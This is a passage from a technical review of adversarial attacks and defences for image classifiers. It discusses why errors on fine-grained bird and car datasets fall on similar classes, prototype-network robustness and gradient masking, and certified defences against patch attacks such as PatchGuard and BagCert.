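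Mopuri and colleagues also attacked 800 images from 117 dog classes on GoogLeNet. All the attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image caused a large share of these dogs to be classified as other dog breeds, and they report a share above 85% for PGD. PGD does not stop at the nearest decision boundary, and it pushed the true label far down the ranking, yet the top label was usually still a dog. Stopping early therefore cannot fully explain why the wrong labels are similar to the true ones. The direction that most quickly lowers the score for one breed probably also raises the scores for similar breeds.

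Ordinary mistakes also favour similar classes, so these results don't show that attacks are special in doing so. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) compared mistakes on clean and attacked images of 1,010 species arranged in an eight-level evolutionary tree. They measured the distance between two species by the height of their lowest shared ancestor. PGD reduced an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy from 31.4% to 12.3%, but the average distance of its mistakes was almost unchanged, at 3.21 on clean images and 3.20 under attack. The researchers attacked only the images that the network had classified correctly, so most of the errors under PGD may be ordinary mistakes carried over. However, the two averages imply a distance of about 3.2 for the new errors alone.

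Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, described in the previous section, showed the same thing for an undefended network. An attack seems to cause many more of the mistakes the network already tends to make.

### How much more it takes to reach an unrelated label

Targeted attacks show whether the boundaries with unrelated classes are unreachable or just further away. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images on Inception v3, a CNN. They optimized a separate attack for each of three measures of perturbation size. Every attack succeeded on every image, so the average perturbation sizes are directly comparable.

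| Size of the perturbation | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Largest change to any pixel value (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Number of pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

A targeted attack toward a random class required three times the L2 distance of an untargeted attack, and one toward the least likely class required seven times. So unrelated classes are further away, as the fine-grained argument predicts. But even the largest change, for the least likely class, was small. It was only about 2.5 steps out of 255 at each pixel, less than a third of the common limit of 8/255.

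The size of the gap depends heavily on how distance is measured. The least likely class is only 2.5 times as far away as the nearest wrong class when distance is the largest change to any pixel value, but over 100 times as far when it is the number of pixels changed. Choosing an unrelated target is therefore a much greater handicap for an attacker who may change only a few pixels than for one who may change every pixel slightly. This resembles the patch model's result for localized attacks, although the changed pixels here are scattered rather than grouped in a patch.

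The quality of the attack affects the size of the perturbation about as much as the target does. DeepFool needed an average L2 distance of 0.91 on the same network, almost as much as the Carlini-Wagner attack needed for a random target. A comparison between similar and dissimilar classes is therefore reliable only if it uses the same attack for both, preferably a strong one.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They used three smaller datasets: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and pictures from 10 AI image generators. For each dataset and resolution, they took the most robust of 16 networks and found the mean squared error at which attacks succeeded on 90% of images. Targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much squared error as untargeted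 ones on average, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as much for the hardest target. In L2 distance, that is about 1.5 to 2 times on average and 1.7 to 2.5 times for the hardest target.

These ratios are smaller than the ImageNet ones, and the choice of classes may be part of the reason. In a set of vegetable seeds, even the hardest target is another seed, whereas the least likely ImageNet class for a dog might be an aeroplane. The difference may also arise because most of the networks were adversarially trained, or because the ratios compare 90% thresholds instead of averages. No pair of classes was practically impossible to attack.

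Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that the extra cost of choosing a target should become negligible as images get larger. Suppose that every class takes up at least a fraction V of the space of possible images. By their argument, reaching a chosen class requires an extra L2 distance of at most about

√(ln(1/V) / π).

For 1,000 classes of equal volume, the extra distance is about 1.5, however many pixels the image has. The L2 distance that corresponds to a fixed average change per pixel grows with image size, so the extra distance is relatively smaller for larger images.

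The proof assumes that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this and found that real classes occupy tiny regions, which makes the guarantee meaningless for real images. The extra distance of 1.5 is also too large to describe ordinary networks, as it is almost five times the 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed for an untargeted attack. In the experiments, the ratio between targeted and untargeted attacks mostly fell as resolution rose, but for the AI-generated pictures it fell and then rose again.

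### Whether swapping one breed for another counts as a failure

Researchers disagree about how to score these errors. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), the source of the sled-dog remark, preferred errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, likewise calls confusion between huskies and malamutes easy to achieve and "relatively benign". Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that many supposedly successful attacks on ImageNet cause plausible mistakes, and ask whether confusing two brown dogs should count as much as misreading a road sign.

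Ma and colleagues adopt this view in their definition of "hierarchical adversarial examples", which count only if the wrong label belongs to a different broad class. The opposing view is that a robust system should not change its answer at all when the change to the image is too small to see. Mopuri and colleagues accept this principle but argue that how serious an error is depends on where people use the system. They therefore make their similarity thresholds adjustable, so a household robot and a military system could have different ones.

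The road sign example shows that errors between similar classes can be harmful. A stop sign and a speed limit sign are both road signs, so most hierarchies would count a swap between them as minor, though it could cause a crash. Jeanneret and colleagues give an example from video surveillance, where labelling "playing" as "running" does little harm but labelling "robbing" as "running" could have severe consequences. Both pairs are human actions, and the second may well look as similar as the first. Similarity in meaning or appearance is therefore a poor measure of how much harm an error would do. Ma and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that users can define their own groups to separate classes whose confusion would be harmful.

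People use a bird classifier to identify species, so confusing two similar species matters. If errors between similar classes were discounted, a dedicated fine-grained classifier would have no errors left to count. Discounting them is easier to justify on ImageNet, where a test may be meant to show whether an attacker can get a dog labeled as something entirely different.

The choice matters mainly for networks with some robustness, since an attacker can usually produce either kind of error on an undefended one. Jeanneret and colleagues tried several attacks on adversarially trained networks. An attack limited to species within a certain distance on the tree reduced accuracy the most, and it beat ordinary PGD when it excluded only the most distant species. An attack aimed at the higher branches caused the most severe errors but succeeded least often. How secure such a network appears can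 therefore depend heavily on whether the score counts every wrong species or only distant ones.

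## What changes inside an attacked bird or car classifier

Counting wrong labels shows which classes attacked images end up in, but not which parts of the image cause the error. To find out, Nakka and Salzmann attacked two kinds of network whose design shows which regions support each class. They then trained the networks to give parts of different species less similar features, and measured whether this made the networks harder to attack.

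### Two networks that show their evidence

Both networks start from an ordinary CNN such as VGG-16, which turns the image into a 7×7 grid with a list of features at each location. From this grid, attentional pooling computes one map, shared by all classes, that weights each location by its general importance, and one map per species that scores how well each location fits that species. To score a species, the network multiplies its map by the shared map at each location and averages the products.

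ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 for CUB-200, and each prototype is the feature vector of a patch from a training photograph. The network measures the squared distance r² between a prototype and the features at every location, then converts it into a similarity:

log((r² + 1) / (r² + 0.00001)).

In ProtoPNet, a patch identical to a prototype scores 11.5, one at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and one at a squared distance of 4 scores 0.22. For each prototype, the network keeps only the best match among the 49 locations. A species' score rises with matches to its own prototypes and falls with matches to those of other species, which carry half the weight when training begins. BagNet averages its evidence over the whole image, but in ProtoPNet a single location can supply all the evidence for a prototype, so an attacker needs to create a false match in only one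 place.

### How four albatrosses changed species

In the albatross experiment, which used PGD, the attentional pooling network confused the beaks of the two species in all four photographs. ProtoPNet made a similar error in only one. In another, it matched the bird's wing to a beak prototype. In the remaining two, it matched part of the background, such as water, to the kind of background prototype that many species share.

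Nakka and Salzmann concluded that the distinctive regions of different species lie too close together in feature space, and that regions with no information about the species still affect the decision. The background matches resemble the uninformative patches in the earlier calculation. Those patches made the similar classes easier to attack only if they responded to a perturbation.

There are too few photographs to tell how often each mechanism occurs, but only one of ProtoPNet's four errors clearly involved a part that two species share. The background errors occurred even though Nakka and Salzmann had cropped the images to the birds, which removes much of the background.

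In VGG-16, each of the 49 locations in the maps receives input from a square roughly 200 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. A location over the water can therefore carry information about the bird, so a match there does not prove that the network used the water.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that adversarial noise can also make ProtoPNet match a prototype to almost any chosen place in a photograph, such as a head prototype to a bird's stomach. Adversarial training reduced the problem but significantly lowered accuracy on CUB-200. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists sensitivity to adversarial examples and compression artefacts among the known weaknesses of these models. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) proposed a stability score that measures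 the share of test images in which a prototype still matches the same body part after noise or a PGD attack on its activation map.

*Birds look like cars* (2025) replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. Training with the car prototypes lowered accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points on average, but further fine-tuning recovered about 9 of them. One of the resulting prototypes linked orange birds with orange cars. If a network can identify birds almost as well by comparing them with cars, the picture attached to a prototype may reveal little about the features that determine the label. A match to a "beak" prototype could reflect colour, texture or something people would not notice.

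### Separating the parts of different species

To remove both weaknesses, Nakka and Salzmann trained the two networks together on the same features. The attention map from attentional pooling multiplies ProtoPNet's similarity maps, so a match in the background counts for almost nothing. Two additional loss terms then rearrange the features. For an image of species y, let x_t be the features at location t, a_t the attention there, and p a prototype. The clustering term is

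Σ_t a_t · min over prototypes p of y of ‖x_t − p‖².

It pulls each location that receives attention towards the nearest prototype of its own species. The separation term is

−Σ_t a_t · min over prototypes p of other species of ‖x_t − p‖².

Because training minimizes the loss, the minus sign pushes the same locations away from the nearest prototype of any other species.

These terms leave the background free to lie close to any prototype, since its attention is near zero. Giving the background more weight by inverting the attention map made training unstable. Nakka and Salzmann instead weighted the locations of each image with the attention maps of all the images in the same training batch. With j running over those images, the full term is

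Σ_j Σ_t a_(j,t) · [λ₁ · (squared distance to the nearest own prototype) − λ₂ · (squared distance to the nearest other prototype)].

The position that shows water in this image usually shows a bird in some other image, so the background also moves towards a prototype of its own species. Each species usually ended up with one background prototype, and these prototypes clustered together across species. Nakka and Salzmann trained without attacked images. They set λ₁ to 10 or 100 and λ₂ to 0.08, so the pull had at least 125 times the weight of the push.

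The table shows their results for networks built on VGG-16. The direct attack is PGD with ten steps.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Direct attack, 2/255 | Direct attack, 8/255 | Attack transferred from another VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200: attentional pooling | 78.0% | 23.5% | 11.7% | 9.6% |
| CUB-200: attentional pooling, separated | 80.4% | 35.3% | 21.8% | 12.9% |
| CUB-200: ProtoPNet | 69.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
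| CUB-200: ProtoPNet, separated | 73.2% | 38.4% | 30.1% | 15.4% |
| Cars: attentional pooling | 91.2% | 28.8% | 6.93% | 12.5% |
| Cars: attentional pooling, separated | 88.5% | 46.5% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Cars: ProtoPNet | 84.5% | 2.23% | 0.00% | 27.8% |
| Cars: ProtoPNet, separated | 83.8% | 47.8% | 32.9% | 23.4% |

Separation made the network much more robust to direct attack and barely reduced its clean accuracy. In the prototype maps for one albatross photograph, plain ProtoPNet responded to a Cape glossy starling prototype even before the attack, and under attack it responded most strongly to prototypes of several wrong species. The separated network still responded most strongly to albatross prototypes under attack, but their similarity scores fell.

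On CUB-200, the separated attention network was also more accurate than an adversarially trained one under attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained network kept 16.9% accuracy under that attack, and its clean accuracy was only 54.9%. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network did better, with 41.2% accuracy compared with 35.3% for the separated network.

On Cars, adversarial training worked far better than separation. Under the basic iterative method, which works like PGD but starts from the original image, Nakka and Salzmann report 53.8% accuracy at 8/255 for the adversarially trained attention network and 28.6% for the one with separation. Using both gave 54.6%, barely more than adversarial training alone. For ProtoPNet, adding separation to adversarial training helped much more, raising accuracy from 16.5% to 55.0%.

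### Signs of gradient masking

A robust network should withstand every attack within the limit, including attacks that do not use its gradients. For the last column of the table, Nakka and Salzmann generated the attacked images using a separate VGG-16 with an ordinary classification layer. This attack did more damage to all four separated networks than the direct attack did, although it should have done less because it used no information about the network under test.

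This pattern is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. An attacker with access to the network's weights can also use the transferred images, so the separated ProtoPNet's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 23.4% on Cars and 15.4% on CUB-200. It could be much lower, because a stronger direct attack might fool the network on many of the images it classified correctly under both attacks.

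The paper's text gives the limit for these transferred attacks as 8/255, but its tables list 2/255 for the attack from VGG-16. If the tables are right, the 23.4% on Cars should be compared with the 47.8% that survived the direct attack at 2/255, which makes the evidence of masking even stronger.

Nakka and Salzmann checked for masking. They found that accuracy fell as the perturbation limit rose, and stated that transferred attacks were less successful than direct ones. This is true for targets built on ResNet-34 and for attacks from DenseNet-121, which has a very different architecture from the targets. The DenseNet-121 attacks left the separated ProtoPNet with 59.7% accuracy on CUB-200. But the statement is false for all the separated VGG-16 networks, where the substitute was most similar to the target.

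The transferred attack reverses the ranking of the prototype networks, leaving plain ProtoPNet with 27.8% accuracy on Cars and the separated version with 23.4%. This doesn't make plain ProtoPNet more robust, since a direct attack reduces its accuracy to zero. Separation may still have helped, but these experiments give only an upper bound on the separated version's robust accuracy.

The separated ProtoPNet's small further loss at a larger perturbation limit is also suspicious, because an undefended network that loses nearly half its correct answers at 2/255 would normally lose most of the rest at 8/255. On CUB-200, a direct attack at 2/255 reduced the network's accuracy from 73.2% to 38.4%, but raising the limit to 8/255 reduced it by only another 8 points. With adversarial training, the same network's accuracy was 48.1% at 2/255 and 28.6% at 8/255.

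Some of this may be due to a weak attack. It used only ten PGD steps and no restarts, and the transferred attack was slightly stronger than the direct one even against plain attentional pooling on CUB-200. The attention map could make the problem worse. Where attention is close to zero, changing the features hardly affects the score, so the gradient is little help in finding changes that would make that location affect the score more. This is only a guess, but attacks with thousands of steps, random restarts and gradient-free methods would test it.

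### How much separation itself contributes

If the narrow gap between species is what makes the networks vulnerable, then pushing species apart should help by itself. Nakka and Salzmann tested each addition to ProtoPNet separately on CUB-200:

| Additions to ProtoPNet | Clean accuracy | Direct attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| Attention | 75.7% | 13.8% |
| Attention and separation term | 69.8% | 0.0% |
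| Attention and clustering term | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| Attention and both terms | 73.2% | 30.1% |

The separation term alone removed all the benefit of attention. It helped only when combined with the clustering term, which kept each species together. The attention network showed the same pattern, with 0.0% for the separation term alone and 21.8% with both terms together.

One possible reason is that a network can widen the gaps between species by scaling up all its features. As with scaling up class scores, this doesn't increase the pixel change needed to cross a boundary. The separation term rewards any increase in distance, while the clustering term penalizes the spread that scaling also causes. These figures also come from the ten-step attack, so masking may have affected them.

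To test the patch explanation, it is more useful to compare separating the features of local parts with separating features of the whole image. Nakka and Salzmann tested two whole-image methods. On CUB-200, these left the attention network with 8.5% and 9.6% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 11.7% for the unmodified network and 21.8% when parts were separated. This is the best evidence in the paper that the local features matter. The advantage almost disappears under the transferred attack, where separating parts left 12.9% accuracy and the better whole-image method left 10.6%.

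Nakka and Salzmann did not test a dataset of dissimilar classes, so their results cannot establish whether separation corrects a weakness specific to similar species or is a general defence. Later work suggests that it is a general defence. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) combined separated prototypes with adversarial training and tested the resulting models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. It reports higher clean and robust accuracy than other defences on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are broad. The gains were modest, including 2.7 points against one type of perturbation on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point against another on CIFAR-100.

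### What happens to a bird's attributes

*Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019) and *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) compared CUB-200 with AWA, a coarser dataset of 50 kinds of animal. Both datasets list attributes that people can name for each class, such as "red belly" or "has claws". The researchers trained a ResNet-152 to classify the images, then trained a second classifier on its features to predict the attributes. The second classifier chooses the class whose attribute list is closest to its prediction. The researchers attacked only the ordinary classifier and observed how the predicted attributes changed.

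With the perturbation limited to 0.01, about 2.5 steps out of 255, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 31% on the birds and from 93.5% to 70.5% on the animals. This fits the claim that attacks succeed more often on similar classes. However, CUB-200 has four times as many classes, and Gulshad and colleagues had about 27 training images per bird species compared with 444 per animal class, which could also explain the larger drop. The attribute-based classifier lost only about 20 points on each dataset, but its smaller loss on birds may mean the perturbation did not transfer well, since the attack was not aimed at that classifier.

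The attributes themselves behaved in a way that the patch argument does not obviously predict. If two species differ in only a few details, a successful attack should need to change only a few attributes slightly. To check this, Gulshad and colleagues took images that changed label under attack and compared two distances:

- d₁, how far the predicted attributes moved during the attack;
- d₂, how far apart the attribute lists of the true class and the wrong class are.

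For the animals, d₁ was smaller than d₂, so the attributes moved only part of the way towards the wrong class. For the birds, the two distances were about equal. Gulshad and colleagues conclude that attributes have to change more in a fine-grained dataset because species share so many of them that an attack must alter many to change the label.

That explanation seems backwards, because species that share more attributes have fewer left to change. It also isn't clear that the change was necessary, since the attack continues after the label changes and may move the attributes well beyond the boundary, especially on a network that is easy to fool. Because the species are similar, d₂ is also smaller to begin with, so a shift of a given size covers more of that distance.

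An attack changes the pixels very little, but it can shift the network's features by as much as the actual difference between two species. A narrow margin cannot explain such a large shift, so the features must respond strongly to small changes in the pixels. The attribute results are therefore at least as much evidence of a large gradient as of a small margin in the earlier formula.

Gulshad and colleagues also used a separate object detector to look for the attributes in the photographs. In one example, the network correctly predicted "blue head" and "red belly" for a painted bunting. After the attack, which did not visibly change the bird's colours, the network predicted "white head" and "white belly" and labelled the bird a herring gull. Detectors can usually find the attributes that both species share, but not the newly predicted ones, because they are not in the photograph.

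In another case, the attack changed the classification from red-winged blackbird to red-faced cormorant. A standard heat map of the regions behind the decision looked almost the same before and after the attack, although the attributes had changed a lot. This matters for the albatross maps as well, because a network may attend to the beak both times and derive completely different features from it.

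The two examples also show that the wrong species does not have to look like the true one, even within a bird dataset. In general, though, Gulshad and colleagues observed that untargeted attacks on CUB-200 led to the nearest wrong class, while attacks on the coarser datasets did not always lead to the most similar one. They supported this observation with examples but did not count how often it held. When they chose the target class at random, attacks succeeded less often on all the datasets.

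### Perturbations built from attributes

Attackers can also use attributes. In *Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models*, Shafiee and Elhamifar (2022) tried universal perturbations on fine-grained classifiers. They argue that one pattern for all images cannot exploit the small differences between similar classes, because those differences vary from class to class.

Their attack learns a separate pattern u_a for each attribute a, such as "red wing". It then combines them into a perturbation for class c:

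e_c = Σ_a ω_(c,a) · u_a.

The weights ω lie between −1 and 1, and a learned function computes them from a description of the class. The attack therefore also works on classes for which the attacker has no training images. The tested models are zero-shot models, which also identify unseen species from descriptions. To choose the right perturbation, the attacker has to know the image's true class or take it from the model's prediction.

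For the painted bunting, the largest weights went to "purple forehead", "purple crown" and "red breast". For the red-winged blackbird, they included "red wing" and "orange wing". So the attack concentrates on the attributes that make a species recognizable, as the patch argument suggests. But each pattern covers the whole image, including the background, and the weights do not show which regions matter.

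The table shows how often each attack fooled DAZLE, a zero-shot model that attends separately to each attribute, on correctly classified images from seen classes. UAP and GAP are earlier attacks that use one pattern for every image.

| Dataset and limit | UAP | GAP | Combined attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, L2 size of 6 | 35% | 27% | 96% |
| AWA, L2 size of 6 | 9% | 11% | 89% |
| CUB-200, largest pixel change of 0.06 | 14% | 89% | 98% |
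| AWA, largest pixel change of 0.06 | 4% | 43% | 82% |

A single pattern that is not tailored to the differences between species can fool a fine-grained classifier most of the time. GAP's single pattern fooled the classifier on 89% of the bird images under the other limit, which may allow much more total change than the L2 limit. On CUB-200 with another zero-shot model, DCN, GAP did slightly better than the combined attributes, with 74% compared with 70%. The results under the L2 limit, however, seem to strongly support the claim that one pattern is not enough.

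AWA is the coarse comparison here, although Shafiee and Elhamifar describe it as fine-grained. Their method's advantage was larger on AWA than on the birds under both limits. If the advantage came from small differences between similar classes, it should have been larger on the birds.

The new method also has two advantages in this comparison, because it uses attributes and a different perturbation for each class. Combining the attribute patterns with equal weights worked much less well, but that also produces one pattern shared by all classes. A better control would learn one pattern per class without attributes.

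Although the attack was designed for a fine-grained classifier, the wrong labels were often unlike the true ones. Many photographs of grey catbirds, Arctic terns and Brandt's cormorants were classified as painted buntings. Shafiee and Elhamifar attribute this to the heavy use of the pattern for a red breast or wing, which few species have. As with universal perturbations on ImageNet, many of the errors fell into a few dominant classes.

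### Classifiers trained on labelled parts

The studies so far used parts that networks had found by themselves, but a network can also learn from images in which people have outlined the parts. Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*. Their model divides an object into parts and passes the result to a very small classifier, and they trained both stages together. On three datasets, it was more accurate and more robust than a ResNet-50. At the same level of robustness, its accuracy on unattacked images was up to 15 points higher.

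The patch explanation can still hold even though a classifier that relies on parts was more robust. The parts here are large and have names, such as a head or a wheel, and the small classifier receives a map of where they are, so it can use their arrangement as well as their presence.

The classes were also broad. According to *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Sitawarin and colleagues used only 11 groups from PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet images with labelled parts. One of Li and colleagues' own adversarially trained networks kept 43.7% accuracy at 8/255 on those 11 groups, but only 18.9% on 125 separate categories. Its clean accuracy fell less, from 91.4% to 70.0%. A part-based model that reliably tells birds from snakes may still confuse two similar birds, since both have the same parts in the same arrangement.

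Li and colleagues raise a different concern about ROCK, another part-based model. One of its steps has no usable gradient, so it may have looked more robust under attack than it is, as with the separated prototypes.

To test part labels on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Li and colleagues had annotators outline the parts in 100 images per class. They trained a network on these images to label the parts in the rest of the training set. Then they trained a ResNet-50 on attacked images in the usual way, but added small layers that had to predict the parts from its internal features at three resolutions. They removed these layers after training, so the final classifier had the same architecture as an ordinary ResNet-50.

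Part labels raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.1% to 39.1% at 4/255 and from 12.6% to 13.6% at 8/255. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 67.1% to 67.8%. Accuracy rose more under an L2 attack, which the training had not covered, from 21.6% to 24.3%. Li and colleagues tested on 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 39% has a margin of error of about one point, and the gain at 4/255 could be chance. The average over all four attacks they tried rose from 19.3% to 20.8%, with a margin of error below half a point, so a small overall improvement is probably real.

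How the network used the part labels may also matter. Three other versions, which predicted the parts at fewer resolutions or left out the connections between resolutions, kept about 37% accuracy at 4/255, slightly less than the network without part labels. A two-stage design like that of Sitawarin and colleagues reached 38.7%, but had more than twice as many parameters. Training with part labels thus brought a small gain on ImageNet, perhaps only with the right design. Li and colleagues did not report the gain separately for similar and dissimilar classes, so it could come from either.

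## Experiments that change how local a classifier is

If relying on small patches makes a classifier easy to attack, classifiers restricted to small patches should be more vulnerable than those that combine distant regions. Researchers have varied locality by shrinking the receptive field, enlarging the filters, replacing convolutions with attention and training on adversarial images. The results differ greatly between localized patch attacks and dense perturbations.

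None of these experiments used a dedicated fine-grained dataset such as CUB-200 or Stanford Cars. They can show whether locality affects adversarial vulnerability, but they give only indirect evidence on whether the effect is larger when classes are similar.

### How many features one patch can reach

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) first attacked an ordinary ResNet-50. They overwrote one square covering 3% of the image, trying five random positions and optimizing the square's pixels with 500 steps of PGD at each. On ImageNet, the network misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images.

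To see how such a small square could do this, they applied the network's final classifier separately to each position in its last grid of features, before averaging. The attack raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4% on ImageNet, and from 15.3% to 56.4% on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as church and golf ball. On ImageNette, a square covering 3% of the picture therefore made the prediction wrong at about an additional 41% of positions.

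A feature in ResNet-50 has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so every feature can receive input from every pixel. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field have far more influence than those near its edge, which is probably why the patch did not change every local prediction.

The number of features within a patch's reach follows from simple counting. Take a single row of pixels, a patch p pixels wide, and features that each see q pixels. The patch affects a feature if the two overlap by at least one pixel. The leftmost affected feature ends on the patch's first pixel and the rightmost begins on its last, which leaves p + q − 1 possible starting points. If the network computes a feature only every s pixels, the patch can affect at most

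w = (p + q − 1) / s, rounded up,

positions in the row, and a square patch can affect w² positions in the image. BagNets compute a feature every 8 pixels. For a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, the formula gives:

| Network | Receptive field | Positions in the grid | Positions the patch can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 9 | 729 | 25 (3%) |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 17 | 676 | 36 (5%) |
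| BagNet, 33 pixels | 33 | 576 | 64 (11%) |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 49 | 49 (100%) |

A small receptive field therefore prevents the attacker from changing most of the evidence. However, BagNet averages the evidence without limiting extreme values. To lower the 17-pixel BagNet's margin by 1, an attacker who controls 36 of the 676 positions has to shift the evidence at each by about 19. Xiang and colleagues found that patch attacks on ResNet-50 do produce unusually large local scores for the wrong class.

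They also tested their defence with its masking step switched off, and could not prove any ImageNette image safe against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. The lack of a proof does not mean that an attack would succeed, so this result does not show how often an unprotected BagNet would fail in practice.

### Guarantees from clipping and masking

One solution is to cap each local score. Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence that Xiang and colleagues describe and test, replaces every local score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1. At any position, the true class can then score at most 2 below a rival. If a patch can affect k positions, and the true class outscores every rival by more than 2k in total across the remaining positions, no patch of that size can change the label.

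This check covers every possible choice of pixels because it does not rely on running an attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that pass the check.

PatchGuard deletes suspicious evidence instead of capping it. For each class in turn, it

1. sets all negative local scores to zero;
2. slides a window of w × w positions over the grid and finds where the evidence for that class is greatest;
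3. deletes the evidence in that window and adds up the rest.

The class with the highest remaining total becomes the label. To see why this works, let t be the evidence for a wrong class outside the patch's reach, and e the evidence that the attacker creates within it. The defence deletes the strongest window, which contains e′. Since the attacked window was one of the candidates, e′ is at least as large as e, so the remaining evidence is

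t + e − e′ ≤ t.

However extreme the patch, a wrong class cannot end up with more evidence than it gets from the rest of the image. The attacker can erase the true class's evidence within the patch's reach, and the defence then deletes the strongest remaining window, so the true class loses at most two windows. PatchGuard certifies an image if the true class still beats every rival after this loss, wherever the patch is placed.

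Suppose a photograph of a sparrow contains 100 units of evidence for the true species, with at most 12 in any window. At least 76 units survive an attack, so the teapot class, with 30 units, cannot win. A similar sparrow species might have 90 units, with at most 10 in any window, so 80 would remain outside the patch's reach. Because 80 exceeds 76, the guarantee can fail, although without an attack the defence would compare about 88 units with 80 and choose the right species.

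*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) introduces BagCert, which converts the local score for each class at each position into a yes-or-no vote. The image is safe if the true class's lead among the positions unaffected by the patch is greater than the number of affected positions. An earlier test required the lead over the whole image to exceed twice that number. For the same network, the new test typically increases the share of images certified by about 3 percentage points.

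The improvement comes from knowing that the affected positions are next to each other. In a row of eleven positions where every third vote goes to the rival, the true class leads by eight votes to three. If an attacker can change three adjacent votes, the earlier test fails because the lead of five is less than twice three. But any three adjacent positions include only two votes for the true class, so the other eight positions favour it by six to two. That lead of four exceeds the three votes the attacker can change.

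The table lists accuracy on clean images first, then certified accuracy. The second version of PatchGuard uses networks that each process only a narrow vertical strip of the image. An undefended ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.1% on ImageNet, 99.6% on ImageNette and 97.0% on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | ImageNet, 2% patch | ImageNette, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% / 7.1% | 94.9% / 60.9% | 84.2% / 9.3% |
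| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% / 26.0% | 95.0% / 86.7% | 83.9% / 47.3% |
| PatchGuard with strips | 43.6% / 15.7% | 92.1% / 79.9% | 84.6% / 57.7% |
| BagCert | – | – | 86% / 60% |

These results demonstrate the mechanism, but they date from 2020 and 2021 and do not show how much protection a newer defence could offer. The guarantees cover only a single patch, and the defender has to set its maximum size in advance.

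Masking accounts for only part of PatchGuard's advantage over Clipped BagNet. Xiang and colleagues also trained their BagNet with the strongest region of the true class hidden, to imitate the defence's later masking. Without this training, PatchGuard certified 13.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Masking therefore added about 6 points, and the training added another 13.

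### Locality as a defence against local changes

These results contradict the simple claim that relying on local evidence makes a classifier vulnerable. When a patch covered 3% of the pixels, the attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to at most 0.1%, while PatchGuard's guaranteed accuracy was 19.7%. The comparison favours ResNet-50, because the attack tried only five patch positions per image, while the guarantee holds for every position.

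Supporters of the claim can reply that ordinary classifiers have no cap or mask, so one extreme patch can decide the label. This is a fair description of most networks, but it implies that the averaging is at fault. A larger receptive field would not solve the problem, because masking works only if there are features the patch cannot affect.

Xiang and colleagues also changed the receptive field while keeping the same classes and defence. The figures are again clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

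| Receptive field of the BagNet | ImageNette, 3% patch | CIFAR-10, 6.2% patch |
|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 96.3% / 82.1% | 87.9% / 20.6% |
| 17 pixels | 94.8% / 83.0% | 83.3% / 26.8% |
| 9 pixels | 91.5% / 79.8% | 75.0% / 37.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the most local network was the least accurate on clean images but had by far the highest certified accuracy. On ImageNette, the three networks differed little. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because a smaller receptive field means a smaller window to delete, which makes the proof easier. Certified accuracy measures what can be proved about each network, which may differ from its accuracy under real attacks.

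Another of their experiments does support part of the patch argument. They capped the local scores of undefended networks at 5 and measured accuracy on clean ImageNette images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%, but the 17-pixel BagNet's fell from 95.9% to 87.9% and the 9-pixel BagNet's from 92.5% to 73.8%. They explain that few small patches can identify the class by themselves, so those few need very high scores to outweigh the rest. So a network restricted to small patches tends to depend on a minority of them, even when the classes are as different as a church and a golf ball.

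### Whether similar classes are harder to protect

The sparrow example implies that a close rival class should make an image harder to certify, and the published figures are consistent with this. Against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, PatchGuard certified 91% of the images it classified correctly on ImageNette and 48% on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many similar classes, but it also has a hundred times as many classes, and either difference could have lowered the figure.

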